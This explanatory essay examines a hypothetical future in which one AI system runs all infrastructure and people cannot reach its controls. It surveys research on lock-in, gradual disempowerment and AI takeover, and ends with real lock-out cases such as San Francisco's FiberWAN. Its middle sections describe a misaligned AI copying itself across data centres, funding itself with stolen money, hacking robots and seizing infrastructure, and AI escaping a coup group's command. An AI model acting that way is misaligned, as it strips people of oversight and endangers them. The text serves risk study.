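# When one automated system runs a civilisation's infrastructure and people cannot reach its controls: mechanisms and long-run outcomes

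## What the scenario is and which conditions define it

Researchers who study the long-run risks of artificial intelligence (AI) sometimes consider a civilisation in which one AI system runs the infrastructure and people have no means to command, repair or replace it. In one city, for example, the software might set the pressure in the water mains, decide which districts get power, order grain and route the lorries that supply the shops. Most days the deliveries would arrive. A resident could request more water pressure on the upper floors, but nobody in the city would have the access needed to change it, and no engineer could run the pumps if the software stopped.

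Nobody has observed a city or civilisation run this way. The closest present-day case is the growing use of AI in operational technology, the computers that control pumps, valves and circuit breakers. In *Principles for the secure integration of artificial intelligence in operational technology*, the American agency CISA and the Australian Signals Directorate warn owners of critical infrastructure that AI models of a plant's process can drift over time and that AI can create ways around safety procedures. Their advice assumes an owner who can step in, and the scenario has no such owner. Some claims about the scenario therefore rest on measurements of present systems, others on partial cases, and many on theory alone.

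### Four conditions

The scenario consists of four conditions that hold at the same time.

1. Central control: one AI system, or a coordinated set of copies under one set of goals, operates power, water, food, transport, communications and industry. This is the controlling system.
2. Exclusion: people have no working means to command, inspect or change the controlling system.
3. Dependence: people's survival and welfare rest on services that only the controlling system supplies.
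4. Loss of human capacity: people no longer have the skills, knowledge, tools and organisation that they would need to run or rebuild infrastructure themselves.

Each of these conditions can hold without the others, as four invented cases show. One program times every traffic light in a country, which is a form of central control, but technicians can overrule it and drivers can manage when the lights are out. A satellite whose operators have lost the command codes keeps sending a time signal, so people are excluded from its controls, but no one uses the signal any more. A desert town depends entirely on one desalination plant for its water, but is in no danger of losing command of the plant because its own engineers can run it by hand at any time. An island state has lost the human capacity to run its power station, so it hires a foreign firm, which it can dismiss and replace.

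The conditions also come in degrees. Central control is weaker while a rival still runs a tenth of the grid. Exclusion has many levels. People may be able to read the system's logs but change nothing, change settings within a fixed range, or switch the system off without being able to change how it works. A city with three days of stored food is more dependent on the system than one with a year's supply. Human capacity declines in stages, from a full staff of working engineers to a few retired ones, and then to written manuals alone.

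Who lacks access also matters. If forty officials can reach the controls and eight million people cannot, the eight million face a political problem, because other people control the system. *What is lock in*, a survey of definitions from the group Formation Research, calls a long-lasting situation "AI-enabled" lock-in if people lead and use an AI system, and "AI-led" lock-in if the AI system itself leads. The survey finds no existing example of AI-led lock-in.

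People can delegate decisions to a system and depend on it without being disempowered, that is, without losing their influence over the course of their civilisation. Hardly any resident of an ordinary city can alter the water pressure or understands the pumps, but the utility employs people who can, and a regulator, a court or an election can make them do it. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) argue in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* that meaningful human agency requires a practical ability, through suitable institutions, to shape the important objectives, challenge decisions and revise the arrangement. It does not require people to supervise every action or understand every component. People often keep this ability when they delegate decisions.

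The full scenario is hard to leave because its conditions reinforce one another. People who lack access to the system can ignore it and build a second one, provided they do not depend on it. If they do depend on it, they can still correct its mistakes as long as they have access. When they are highly dependent and have no access, their remaining way out is to run things by hand, but they have lost the capacity to do so. Central control also means there is no neighbouring supplier to help.

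Other researchers sort such cases by their results. In *The Loss of Control Playbook*, Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025) grade loss of control over AI by severity and persistence into three degrees, called Deviation, Bounded Loss of Control and Strict Loss of Control. They arrived at these by placing twelve scenarios from the literature on a graph, with economic impact standing in for severity. Both axes run from 0 to 100 on an arbitrary scale, so the graph ranks the scenarios but does not measure them. A system that runs the water supply well does little economic damage, so it would rank low on severity even if people were completely shut out of its controls. As long as things go smoothly, grading by results can therefore miss the structure that the four conditions describe.

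### Why the system need be neither hostile nor conscious

The four conditions don't cover the controlling system's goals or whether it experiences anything. Suppose a water program keeps the pressure steady and rejects any command without a valid digital signature, which is ordinary good security. If the last people with the signing keys die before anyone renews them, the program will reject all commands, including those from the engineers who wrote it.

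Sienicki and Sienicki list the more general sources of dangerous behaviour: badly specified objectives, unexpected generalisation (a system behaves one way in training and another way in new circumstances), harmful use by people, and institutions with unsafe incentives. None of these requires the machine to be malicious. They grant that a system that plans may choose actions that keep it running or gain it resources, because these help it complete its task. But they add that this depends on the system and its constraints, and that it does not follow that every capable AI must seek power or resist intervention.

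People may be excluded gradually, without a decision or a breakthrough. *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), by Kulveit and colleagues, argues that people could lose their influence over key societal systems through many small shifts in how those systems operate and interact. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) considers this account together with a similar one by Kasirzadeh, and criticises it for what it omits about mechanisms. The definition of the scenario does not depend on this dispute, because it describes a state of affairs and leaves open how people got there.

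Fiction writers explored much of this scenario long before AI researchers did. E. M. Forster's *The Machine Stops* (1909) isolates dependence. People live underground on air, light and food from one Machine, which nobody understands as a whole. They complain about faults to the Committee of the Mending Apparatus, but eventually the Mending Apparatus itself needs repair. In Philip K. Dick's "Autofac" (1955), which illustrates central control, a network of automatic factories from a past war still controls production, and the survivors cannot persuade it to stop. In Greg Bear's *Strength of Stones* (1981), automated cities have expelled their inhabitants into the wilderness, so people are completely excluded but no longer dependent. In Tsutomu Nihei's manga *Blame!* (1997–2003), people are excluded because a retrovirus has deleted the gene that gives them access to the control network, and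 the building machines keep building without instructions. These stories help a reader imagine the conditions one at a time, but they are not evidence, because an author decides how the machine behaves.

### One system, many copies, and the singleton

Dick's survivors make some headway by setting neighbouring factories to fight over rare materials. This works only because the factories have separate interests, so their network is not a single system under the definition above. Ten thousand copies of the same software, spread across ten thousand substations, are one controlling system if they coordinate under one set of goals, while two copies that serve rival owners are two systems. As a rough test, a network is more than one system if people could bargain with one part against another.

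The philosopher Nick Bostrom (2005), in *What is a Singleton?*, uses the broader term "singleton" for a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level. Its powers include preventing any internal or external threat to its own existence and supremacy, and exerting effective control over the major features of its domain. A singleton need not be monolithic. It could be a democratic world republic with a great variety of independent people inside it, a dictatorship, or a superintelligent machine. Bostrom also counts a world in which all advanced cultures have come to accept fundamentally the same values.

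A controlling system and a singleton are thus different things, though one system can be both. The democratic republic is a singleton, but its citizens decide its goals, so people are not excluded from the controls. An AI system might run all the world's infrastructure and still be unable to stop an army from bombing its data centres, so it would lack the first of a singleton's two powers. The scenario is most stable when an AI system operates the infrastructure, keeps people from the controls and can defeat any challenge. Bostrom suggests that a superintelligent singleton might enforce only certain background conditions and stay nearly undetectable in daily life.

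Bostrom holds that a singleton could be good, bad or neutral. A good one could prevent arms races and other coordination failures that separate powers may be unable to solve. He worries that a bad one would have no outside societies to help correct its failures. When a single state stagnates or adopts a ruinous economic system, rivals may overtake or invade it, some of its people can emigrate, foreign technology filters in, and better-run neighbours serve as models for reform. Bostrom thought it more likely than not that life from Earth will eventually form a singleton, mainly because human societies have grown from bands to nation states and beyond. He also called the question open, and a long historical trend is fairly weak evidence of where that trend will end.

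### Two definitions of lock-in

Bostrom adds that a singleton, once formed, might be perpetually stable. Later writers call this possibility lock-in, but they disagree about its definition. In *The precipice* (2020), the philosopher Toby Ord says lock-in occurs when key aspects of a civilisation's future become "almost impossible to change". In *AGI and Lock-in* (2023), Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman say an important feature of the long-run future becomes locked in at a given time if there is notable uncertainty about it before that time and much less afterwards, so that far fewer possibilities keep a non-trivial probability.

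Suppose that in one decade five forms of government each have a 20% chance of prevailing in the year 3000, and that in the next decade one of them has a 96% chance and the other four have 1% each. Lock-in happened between those two decades. These are the probabilities that an imagined observer would assign after seeing the course of millions of civilisations like ours, while still treating effectively unpredictable things, such as the weather, as random.

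Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman prefer their version because Ord's depends on whether somebody is able to make a change, which requires settling who counts as somebody and which options they have. This is difficult for a controlling system. Such a system may well have write access to its own files and so be able to replace its goals. If its designers built it to avoid doing that, it is unclear whether a change of goals is almost impossible or merely something the system will not do. The definition by uncertainty avoids this question because only the probability of the change matters. Its drawback, which Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman acknowledge, is that it does not distinguish a rash decision to fix one person's current best guess about society from the settled view of a thoughtful society that has reflected for a long time and remains open to changing its mind.

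The scenario can meet one definition of lock-in without meeting the other. Suppose people have lost all access to the controlling system, and nobody can say whether it will run for ten thousand years, break down in sixty, or slowly drift towards other goals. Lock-in has occurred if "almost impossible to change" means impossible for people to change. It has not occurred under the definition based on uncertainty, because the range of possible futures is as wide as before, even though people no longer choose among them. Exclusion therefore becomes lock-in only when some important feature of the long-run future is also very unlikely to change from any cause, including the system's own faults. Whether an AI system could hold its goals steady for that long is a separate question.

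Formation Research defines lock-in broadly, requiring only that a feature of the world stay stable, within reasonable error bounds, for a long time. The Great Wall of China therefore qualifies. *Persistent Path-Dependence*, an essay by Forethought, a research group on the long-term future, sets a stricter test. To matter in the way extinction matters, an effect must be one that could easily have failed to occur, is likely to last for a meaningful fraction of civilisation's lifetime, and predictably changes how valuable the future is. A controlling system that kept trains on a particular timetable for a million years would be persistent enough, but it would probably fail this test because the timetable would have little predictable effect on the future's value.

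### Extinction, collapse and disempowerment

Lock-in can make good or bad conditions permanent. Sienicki and Sienicki distinguish three bad endpoints. Human extinction means that no living member of *Homo sapiens* remains. In an irreversible civilisational collapse, people may survive, but they have permanently lost the capacity to preserve or restore a viable civilisation. Permanent human disempowerment means that humanity has lost meaningful influence over the long-term course of civilisation and has no realistic way to regain it, though people may still be healthy and materially well off.

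Ord's classification is close to this one but has a different third member. Alongside extinction and unrecoverable collapse, he lists the unrecoverable dystopia, a civilisation that is intact but fixed in a terrible form with little or no value. A disempowered population might live comfortably, and reasonable people disagree on the moral question of whether its world has little value. Ord divides dystopias into those that nearly everyone dislikes but cannot coordinate to change, those that a small group enforces on the rest, and those that people want because they are misguided. A population that praises its controlling system, as Forster's characters do, could belong to the third kind.

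Extinction could come without a separate stage of collapse, and a large, healthy population could be permanently disempowered without any catastrophe, so the endpoints are not successive levels of damage. Let C be a civilisation-scale catastrophe that AI brings about, and let E be the event that at least one of the endpoints occurs. Then P(E) = P(E and C) + P(E and not C). The second term includes disempowerment without a catastrophe, and estimating the risk from catastrophes alone amounts to setting that term to zero.

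Multiplying the chances of avoiding each endpoint gives the chance of avoiding all three only if the endpoints are independent. Suppose, for illustration, that humanity has a 90% chance of avoiding each one. Multiplying gives about 73%, but without independence the answer can be anywhere from 70% to 90%. In the scenario the failures plausibly share causes, since people who can no longer run a power grid are less able both to rebuild after a breakdown and to take back control if there is no breakdown. Such shared causes would push the figure towards 90%, because the same futures would contain several endpoints at once.

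Each endpoint also needs its own argument. The four conditions come closest to disempowerment, which would follow from exclusion if no realistic way back remained. Collapse also requires that the system fail and that survivors never recover enough capacity. Extinction requires the most. People live in many places and rely on infrastructure to very different degrees, so showing that a failure would ruin every large city doesn't explain why the last villages would die out. Permanence is a further claim. If a country has had no power grid for thirty years, its collapse has been long, but anyone who calls it irreversible still has to explain what would prevent later generations from building one.

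## How control of infrastructure could come to rest with one system

Control of infrastructure is widely dispersed today. A national grid, a city's waterworks and a container port have different owners, who bought their equipment in different decades and employ people to run it. For one AI system to operate all three, AI must take over decisions that people make now, and the same system must take over all of them. Most of the published argument is about whether AI will take over these decisions. It is harder to establish that a single system would do so, and some of the reasons to expect AI to take over are also reasons to doubt that one system would control everything.

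### Advice and control today

Software can help run a power station without controlling any part of it. If a program forecasts tomorrow's demand and an engineer decides which generators to start, the program only advises. If it writes the whole schedule and the engineer approves it, its role is still formally advisory. Once it starts the generators itself and the engineer can object only afterwards, it has control. Long before AI, protective relays cut off faulty power lines faster than any person could, but this kind of plain automation follows fixed rules that engineers wrote and can read. An AI model's behaviour comes from training, and its owner can't tell in advance what it will do by inspecting it.

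Advice can turn into control without any change in the rules. Suppose a program proposes 400 switching actions in a shift and the engineer has time to check only 20 properly. She signs all 400, but she has decided at most 5% of them herself. The blogger thezvi, in *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI*, doubts that human oversight is worth much when the overseers know they don't understand what is happening and expect to lose their jobs if they slow the AI down.

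There is little public evidence on how far operators have moved from taking a model's advice to giving it control. The clearest official sign is the guidance on operational technology that CISA and the Australian Signals Directorate issued on 3 December 2025 with seven other agencies, from the United States, Canada, Germany, the Netherlands, New Zealand and the United Kingdom. The existence of joint guidance suggests that some operators were probably considering this move, but it doesn't show how many plants already let a model open a valve.

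The guidance makes owners and operators responsible for managing the risks of AI so that essential services stay available and reliable. CISA and the Australian Signals Directorate warn that process models can drift. When that happens, an alert operator can reject a poor suggestion from an advisory program, but a program with control acts on the error. The company's responsibility therefore means little unless someone at the plant still has the knowledge and authority to overrule the program, and guidance can't force a company to keep employing that person when its competitors have stopped doing so.

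### Delegation under competition

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), in *Superintelligence Strategy*, describe how competition could remove that person without anyone deciding to surrender authority. For example, if one freight firm lets AI plan its routes and cuts its prices, a rival has to follow or lose customers. The rival's managers try to check the AI's plans, but checking takes too long for the firm to compete, so it lets AI replace the managers too. Once AI-run firms set the pace of business, everyone needs more AI to keep up, which Hendrycks and colleagues call self-reinforcing dependence. In their account, the systems start with emails and administrative tasks and end up running supply chains that no person could manage. Meanwhile, switching the systems off becomes more expensive, and people lose the skills to take over. Armed forces also come to depend on AI, because a force without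 it would lose to one that had it.

Competition pushes the freight firms to delegate because their customers can leave. A water company's customers can't switch suppliers, so it can't lose them to a rival with better AI. Pressure to delegate has to come from shareholders, or from a regulator who compares the company's costs with those of other regions, and a regulator can also order every company to keep a trained crew. Competitive delegation should therefore spread faster through logistics and industry than through water and power, which it would reach mainly through pressure on budgets.

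Kulveit and colleagues explain in *Gradual Disempowerment* why institutions might not stop the process. They argue that governments, markets and cultures broadly serve people at present partly because people steer them openly, by voting and choosing what to buy, and partly because institutions need people's labour and thought, so they have to keep people alive and able to work. This dependence is easy to overlook because every society so far has had it. Power engineers can black out a capital by striking, so ministers listen to them. A government funded by taxes on wages has a reason to care whether its citizens can earn, and loses that reason if it is funded by taxes on AI profits instead.

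On this argument, when AI removes the need for human labour and thought, people's open influence weakens too. Companies that gain from replacing people can spend the proceeds on lobbying for laws that let them replace more. In *Position*, a conference version of the argument, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues argue that these distortions reinforce one another, because economic power shapes politics and culture, which in turn shape economic behaviour. They think the loss of influence could become effectively irreversible. All of this could happen without any AI disobeying or seeking power.

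thezvi finds the argument, if anything, too mild, and places less weight on taxes than on force. Even dictators have had to keep their people fed and fit to fight, and to fear a revolt, and a ruler with AI would have less need to do either. thezvi also supplies a premise that the paper leaves unstated: owners will set their AI systems to act autonomously, because those who insist on staying in charge will lose to those who don't. The economist Tyler Cowen had responded to the paper, and thezvi takes him to assume that every AI will have a human owner who controls it. If the added premise holds, ownership and control come apart.

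The main critical reply, *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, accepts that most people might lose their influence but denies that everyone would. Wages may vanish, but the income would then go to the people who own capital, and AI could invest it for them. If AI systems did earn wages, competition from ever more copies might push those wages down to the cost of computing, or governments could tax them at more than 50%. In politics, the few dozen people who lead the dominant states and AI companies would have truthful AI advisers and would see their own loss of power coming, provided that researchers had solved alignment, the problem of making AI do what people intend. The likely result is therefore extreme concentration of power in human hands. The reply puts the disempowerment of all humans, with alignment solved, at about a tenth as likely as either that concentration or a catastrophe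 from misaligned AI. This estimate is a guess in a set of rough notes.

The economic part of the reply depends on property rights, and those depend on a state that enforces them. A pensioner's shares are worth little if the courts and the land registry run on AI that nobody can instruct. Control can also survive in name only. Britain still collects taxes in the King's name, but the King has almost no say in how the government spends them. Kings lost their powers through civil war, an execution and revolution, however, so the comparison also suggests that the present holders of power would notice they were losing it and fight.

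The political part depends on whether a few leaders could agree to hold back. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* compares their position to a repeated prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player gains by cheating once but both do better over time if neither cheats. In an invented example, two firms choose each year whether to keep people in charge. If both do, each earns 3. If one automates alone, it earns 5 and the other earns 0. If both automate, each earns 1. In any single year, a firm earns more by automating, whatever the other does. Now suppose each promises to keep people in charge only as long as the other does, and let δ be the weight a firm gives to next year's earnings compared with this year's. Keeping the promise is worth 3/(1 − δ), and breaking it is worth 5 + δ/(1 − δ), so the promise holds if δ is at least 1/2.

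The agreement can fail if a firm cannot see that its rival has secretly automated, or if one bad year bankrupts the firm before it can retaliate. A handful of governments might avoid both problems, but thousands of freight firms probably wouldn't without a government to police them. thezvi thinks it would be much harder to coordinate against using AI than against developing it, because every firm and person has something to gain from using it.

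Petr Jedlička, in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that in *Gradual Disempowerment* feedback always makes matters worse and people hardly fight back. He points to the English textile workers who smashed power looms in 1811–1812, the rioters who attacked threshing machines in 1830–1834, and the writers in the American film industry who have used strikes and bargaining to demand rules on AI. The same objection can be made to Hendrycks and colleagues' account of dependence, in which each gain in efficiency leads only to more delegation. Jedlička grants that the direct effects of the machine-breaking were often short-lived, and he expects people whose jobs depend on AI to form a bloc to defend it. His cases make it less likely that people would be disempowered without resisting, but they are weaker evidence that resistance would succeed.

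Delegation can also make people dependent on an AI without ending their control over it, as long as they keep institutions that can change what the AI does. Sienicki and Sienicki warn that many decisions to delegate, each reasonable by itself, could together weaken those institutions.

### A small group that loses command of its own AI

A coup normally needs the cooperation of many people, any of whom may refuse. Soldiers can decline to fire, and engineers can cut the power to the palace. A small group whose AI does all these jobs does not need to persuade anyone. For example, a head of government could have AI take over military logistics and then the power grid's control rooms, dismissing the staff at each stage. The plan can fail while the group still needs people to repair lines and guard buildings. If it succeeds, only the group can still reach the controls. The full scenario requires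 that the group also lose control of the system.

The critics of gradual disempowerment would expect the process to stop there, with a few powerful people and their obedient machines. But a commenter in the discussion of *AI-enabled coups* argues that people who attempt such a coup would make it very easy for misaligned AI to seize power for itself, because they have to trust the AI to carry out the coup and can't easily use other people to keep it in check. The commenter also points out that an AI which took over a country and then handed power to the person who gave the order would seem to be well aligned. However, a coup tests obedience only once, and the rulers would need the AI to obey for decades, through changes of software and of ruler. They could also lose command in simpler ways. An ageing dictator who fears rivals has a motive to keep the access codes to himself, in which case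 they would be lost when he died.

### Seizure by a misaligned AI

A misaligned AI, meaning one that pursues goals its makers did not intend, might take control without anyone delegating it. Chin (2025), in *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks*, lists sudden and gradual loss of control as separate risks, and says that writers on AI catastrophe rarely give concrete steps from present systems to the harm they fear. Hendrycks and colleagues give steps for two ways this could happen.

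The first version starts with AI that does AI research. Suppose that one system researches at 100 times human speed and that its developer runs 10,000 copies. Hendrycks and colleagues point out that even a tenfold overall speed-up would fit a decade of development into a year, though they don't use these numbers to make a forecast. Each generation designs the next, so safeguards that are only partly reliable on today's systems have to hold for successors that nobody has tested. Hendrycks and colleagues consider loss of control highly likely if people run this process as fast as they can. They base this on the difficulty of testing its later stages safely, and no experiment has measured the probability.

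The second version needs only one person to release a capable AI without safeguards. The AI copies itself to scattered data centres and pays for them with stolen money. It then hacks humanoid robots, uses them to spread biological weapons, and slowly rebuilds infrastructure under its exclusive control. Hendrycks and colleagues call present robots rudimentary and earlier attempts impotent, such as ChaosGPT, an agent instructed to cause harm. The plan could also fail if defenders found the copies early or if the robots could not rebuild the infrastructure.

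Both versions would lead to central control more directly than competitive delegation does, since copies that share a goal have no rival owners to keep them apart. But an AI that kills nearly everyone does not produce this scenario, in which people are alive and depend on its services. This route leads there only if the AI keeps supplying people, whether because its goals include them, because it still needs their labour, or because feeding them takes few of its resources. Bales, in *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment*, identifies a gap earlier in the argument. Much of the discussion tries to show that AI systems might soon seize vast power, but showing that humans would be disempowered also requires showing what the systems would do with that power.

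### An institution founded by agreement

People might also hand over control on purpose. States that fear war over AI could agree to put power, shipping and food reserves under a central institution that AI runs, because each would rather have a neutral administrator than a rival in charge. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* gives another motive, which is that humans are selfish and often incompetent, aligned AI could govern far better, and refusing to hand over control to it could be a grave mistake. thezvi accepts that people could plan for a future that is good but out of their control, but thinks this would be very hard.

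The closest proposal in *Superintelligence Strategy* is an international consortium to develop AI, modelled on the physics laboratory CERN. Hendrycks and colleagues liken it to the Baruch Plan, the 1946 American proposal to put atomic energy under an international authority, which the Soviet Union opposed. They report that policymakers have shown less interest in such a consortium than in a national project. They also expect a voluntary halt to AI development to fail, because armed forces want the capabilities it would forbid and no state could verify that the others had stopped. An AI-run institution would have the same difficulty, since a member could keep a second system in reserve.

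A successful treaty need not shut people out. The founders could keep a procedure for amending the AI's instructions, as most treaties and constitutions do. They would have to give it up deliberately, perhaps because each member feared that another would take control of it. The institution might still change after that. Of the four routes, agreement is the only one where exclusion could be a considered choice, so it also gives people the best opportunity to refuse exclusion.

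### From AI everywhere to one system

Even if AI came to run everything, it could still be thousands of systems with different owners. The arguments about competition predict this, because the pressure to delegate comes from rivals. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* sympathetically reconstructs how everyone might lose influence, in a scenario with about twenty leading AI companies and hundreds of smaller firms that adapt those companies' models. People could be excluded from control in such a world even though no single system was in control. For competition to end in one system, it must last long enough to push people out and then stop.

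Economies of scale could lead utilities in many countries to use the same AI model. A developer pays to train a model once and can then run as many copies as its chips allow, so the company with the most customers can afford the best model. Hendrycks and colleagues say that investment in AI training has doubled every year for nearly a decade, and Jedlička notes that a small number of American corporations control leading AI research. If a utility in each of forty countries used the same model but set the goals of its own copies, there would still be forty separate systems. But training could give every copy the same unintended goal without the utilities knowing, and the copies might then act together as one system, whatever the utilities wanted.

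Interconnection is a second reason to expect consolidation. Power stations need water and water pumps need electricity, so a single controller could plan for both and avoid waste. But separate controllers could achieve much of the same gain. A water company that pumps at night because power is cheap then coordinates with the grid through prices. Railways coordinated through common standards. Jedlička recounts how a British law of 1846 settled a conflict over the distance between the rails, and how the American Civil War helped one gauge replace more than twenty in the United States. Trains could then cross from one company's track to another's, but the companies remained separate. Similarly, AI systems could use shared protocols to exchange power and freight even if their goals differed.

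Rival states are the strongest obstacle to a worldwide system. Hendrycks and colleagues consider an American project to build superintelligence, meaning AI far better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks, in a desert compound. Satellites could detect the compound, missiles could reach it, and China would not wait passively for American dictates. They expect states to deter each other's bids for dominance by threatening sabotage, from covert interference with training runs to strikes on data centres, and call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction. It would work best against a visible project at a single site, and less well against a slow merger of logistics networks, which would give rivals no obvious moment to strike.

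Governments also regulate AI differently. Jedlička contrasts the European Union's stricter law and China's binding rules with the largely voluntary American approach, and considers full global standardisation unlikely. He therefore expects AI to spread at different speeds and along different paths, whereas *Gradual Disempowerment* predicts a global outcome.

Competition authorities could slow consolidation within a country by blocking mergers that would leave customers with one supplier. But merger law is mostly about ownership, and forty utilities could all use the same AI without merging. Governments also already tolerate local monopolies in grids and water networks, because a second set of wires or pipes would be wasteful.

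Old equipment is a more practical obstacle. Operators of critical infrastructure may leave software unpatched for years or even decades, according to Hendrycks and colleagues, because the plant can't stop, the supplier has gone out of business, or other machines require the old version. A single system would have to work with all of this equipment, and people would have to connect it plant by plant, which gives each owner a chance to refuse. But a hostile AI wouldn't need permission to connect, and unpatched software would give it a way in.

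These obstacles are much weaker inside one country than between countries. A government can order its utilities to adopt a common system, exempt them from competition law and pay to replace old equipment.

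## How people lose the means to command the system

A government that puts its utilities under one AI system would normally keep several ways to give the system orders. People are completely shut out only when all of these have failed, and they can fail one at a time over many years. For example, an engineer who wants to shut one gate of a dam the system runs needs the right to give the order, some idea of what the order will do, proof of who she is, a control to give it with, and enough time. If the software won't accept her order, she needs to be able to reach the gate herself.

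### Six layers of access

People can lose command of the system by losing their credentials, which are the passwords and cryptographic keys that the software checks before it accepts a command. An engineer without them is locked out, just as an intruder would be. People forget passwords, die without passing them on, or store keys on hardware that stops working. Nobody can reconstruct a good cryptographic key once it is lost, because any method for doing so would also work for a thief.

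People can lose the interfaces that carry their orders. A sluice gate, for example, may once have had a handwheel and a switch in a local control room. Owners remove these controls because they cost money to maintain and vandals can tamper with them. Every order then has to go through the controlling system's own software, and an engineer with a valid key may find that the latest version has no command for closing an individual gate.

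People can fall back on physical entry. An engineer can go to a dam and cut the power to the gate's motor, unless the door lock depends on the network or the builders designed the site to withstand sabotage. But breaking into one dam doesn't give anyone command of the copies of the system that run in a thousand other buildings.

A dam's control software will accept a valid key from anyone, even a thief, but an engineer who needs help to shut a gate may find that her colleagues refuse unless someone with the legal authority to decide has ordered it. There may be no one with that authority, because the ministry that owned the dam has closed or because the dam serves three countries that never agreed on a procedure for changing its instructions.

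Comprehension fails when nobody can tell what an order would do. If shutting the gate might cut off cooling water to a power station downstream, an engineer who has every other means of access may reasonably leave the gate open.

A fast system can carry out a decision before anyone can intervene. If it rebalances water and power every second, the situation will have changed by the time an engineer has read an alarm. She can still set limits in advance, such as a maximum water level. People therefore lose control over individual decisions first, and may keep control over the rules for much longer.

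People can use physical force to get around a lost password, and often a missing control panel. Force doesn't help them predict the downstream effects of a change or give them more time to act. A society could therefore keep full access to the system's controls and still be unable to give a useful order.

Sienicki and Sienicki define control similarly, as the combined capacity of developers, governments and other institutions to understand, evaluate, monitor, constrain and interrupt what AI does. They call the difference between the AI's capabilities and this capacity the capability–control gap. They admit that neither quantity has an agreed measure, and that a widening gap need not mean control is inadequate, since the safeguards may still be more than sufficient. The separate layers of control are easier to check, because an inspector can find out who holds the keys, whether the handwheel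 still turns and who may order its use.

### San Francisco's FiberWAN network, 2008

From 9 to 21 July 2008, San Francisco's technology department could not control the city's computer network, FiberWAN, although the network kept working. FiberWAN carried email, databases and internet access for more than 65 city departments, and only Terry Childs, the city's principal network engineer, knew the passwords. The fullest official account is the California Court of Appeal's *People v. Childs* (2013).

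At first, all the network engineers had access. Then Childs worked on FiberWAN alone for some months while his assistant was on another assignment. When the assistant came back in the spring of 2007, he found that the passwords had changed. Their manager learned of this in May. He saw that this made Childs a single point of failure, meaning one part whose loss disables the whole. But he needed the network finished and feared that Childs would work less if challenged, so he didn't pursue it. When Childs took extended leave, he gave the manager a sealed envelope that he said contained the passwords. The manager later returned it unopened to prove that he hadn't used them.

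The manager was also counting on engineers being able to plug into a router's console port, a socket on the device itself, which normally lets them restart the router and set a new password. But Childs had stored the routers' configurations, the instructions that make them work, only in memory that loses its contents when the power goes off, so restarting a router would have erased its configuration. On the departments' own devices, he had disabled password recovery. The manager and one agency's security officer had approved this for that agency as a protection against hackers, and Childs then applied it across the city. On 8 July he disabled the console ports on the five core routers, and the next morning he set those routers to accept commands from only one particular computer.

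Later that day the city told Childs it was reassigning him and asked for the passwords. He gave false ones. For twelve days city staff and outside experts tried to get in. Meanwhile they couldn't diagnose faults, change the configurations or add new departments, and they postponed maintenance on the data centre's power supply because a power cut might have erased the configurations. Police arrested Childs on 12 July. On 21 July, through his lawyer, he gave the passwords and backup configurations to the mayor, Gavin Newsom. The first attempt to log in failed, and Childs had to supply more information.

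The lock-out cost the city $646,000 in consultants' fees and $220,000 in staff time. An expert put the cost of rebuilding the configurations from scratch at $300,000, but that would have disrupted the network, perhaps for days.

Childs testified that he had been protecting the network from managers who were careless about security. A jury convicted him, and the appeal court upheld the verdict. The city's legal authority could put him in prison but had no effect on the routers, so it helped only because a person held the passwords and could hand them over. The case also suggests that exclusion might be hard to notice from outside. The network had no outages in those twelve days, so an office worker sending email would have had no sign that nobody could administer it.

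### Facebook's outage, October 2021

On 4 October 2021, Facebook's engineers accidentally locked themselves out. According to Facebook (2021), someone issued a command during routine maintenance to assess the spare capacity of the backbone, the company's network between its data centres. The command disconnected all the data centres. The engineers did not recognise what it would do, and the auditing tool that should have blocked it failed because of a bug. In Communications of the ACM, the security expert Johnny Young called it alarming that this tool could be a single point of failure.

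An automatic rule then made the outage worse. Facebook's smaller facilities answer queries to the domain name system (DNS), which translates web names into numerical addresses. A facility that can't reach the data centres stops advertising its location to the rest of the internet, because its connection is usually faulty. This is sensible when one facility has a problem, but with the backbone down, every facility did it, and the rest of the internet could no longer find Facebook's servers, though they were still running.

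During Facebook's October 2021 outage, engineers could not reach the data centres remotely as usual because that access depended on the failed network. Their separate emergency connection was down as well, and many of their diagnostic tools needed DNS, which was also down. The company therefore sent people to the data centres. Snopes' *What Caused the October 2021 Facebook Outage?* (2021) reports that digital badges had stopped working and that employees were locked out of their offices. The data centres are designed to be hard to enter, and their routers are hard to alter even with physical access, so activating the procedures that let engineers in and allowed them to work on the machines took extra time.

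After the staff reconnected the backbone, they still had to bring services back gradually. Individual data centres had reported drops in power use of tens of megawatts, and restoring full load suddenly could have damaged electrical systems or caused new crashes. The staff had practised for this in drills that took whole regions offline, though never the entire backbone. CSO Online put the outage at six hours, while the network-monitoring firm ThousandEyes said the service was unavailable for more than seven.

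Facebook recovered because its engineers could use things that didn't depend on its network, including roads, vehicles and the public telephone system. In the full scenario, the controlling system would also run transport and communications, so a similar fault could disable everything in the building and keep the repair crew from reaching it. Facebook acknowledged that its protection against intruders slowed the recovery, but judged that better security every day outweighs a slower recovery from a rare event. That judgement is reasonable as long as recovery remains possible.

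### The frozen Parity wallets, November 2017

The third lock-out, which has not ended, happened on Ethereum, a digital currency network on which many independent computers keep the same ledger and run the same small programs, called smart contracts. Hacking Distributed (2017) explains that other programs rely on the rule that nobody can edit a contract after its release. The code at an address can only stay as it is or disappear.

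Parity Technologies supplied wallets, which are contracts that hold the currency ether and pay it out only after several people approve. Most of the wallets' working code sat in one shared contract, the library. After thieves took $32 million in July 2017, Parity released a new version. In its post-mortem, quoted by Sophos, Parity says it changed as little as possible of the code, which experts had already audited. The library therefore behaved like an ordinary wallet. Someone had to initialise it to give it an owner, and it contained a self-destruct function meant for retiring unused wallets.

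Parity never initialised the library, so it had no owner. According to the law firm Proskauer, a programmer pointed this out in early August and recommended initialising it, but Parity failed to act. On 6 November a user called devops199, who was experimenting with the earlier flaw, became the library's owner and triggered its self-destruct function. "I accidentally killed it," the user wrote in *anyone can kill your contract*, a thread on the code-sharing site GitHub. Parity counted 587 affected wallets holding 513,774.16 ether, then worth about $162 million, according to IBTimes UK's *Ethereum wallet firm was warned about critical bug*.

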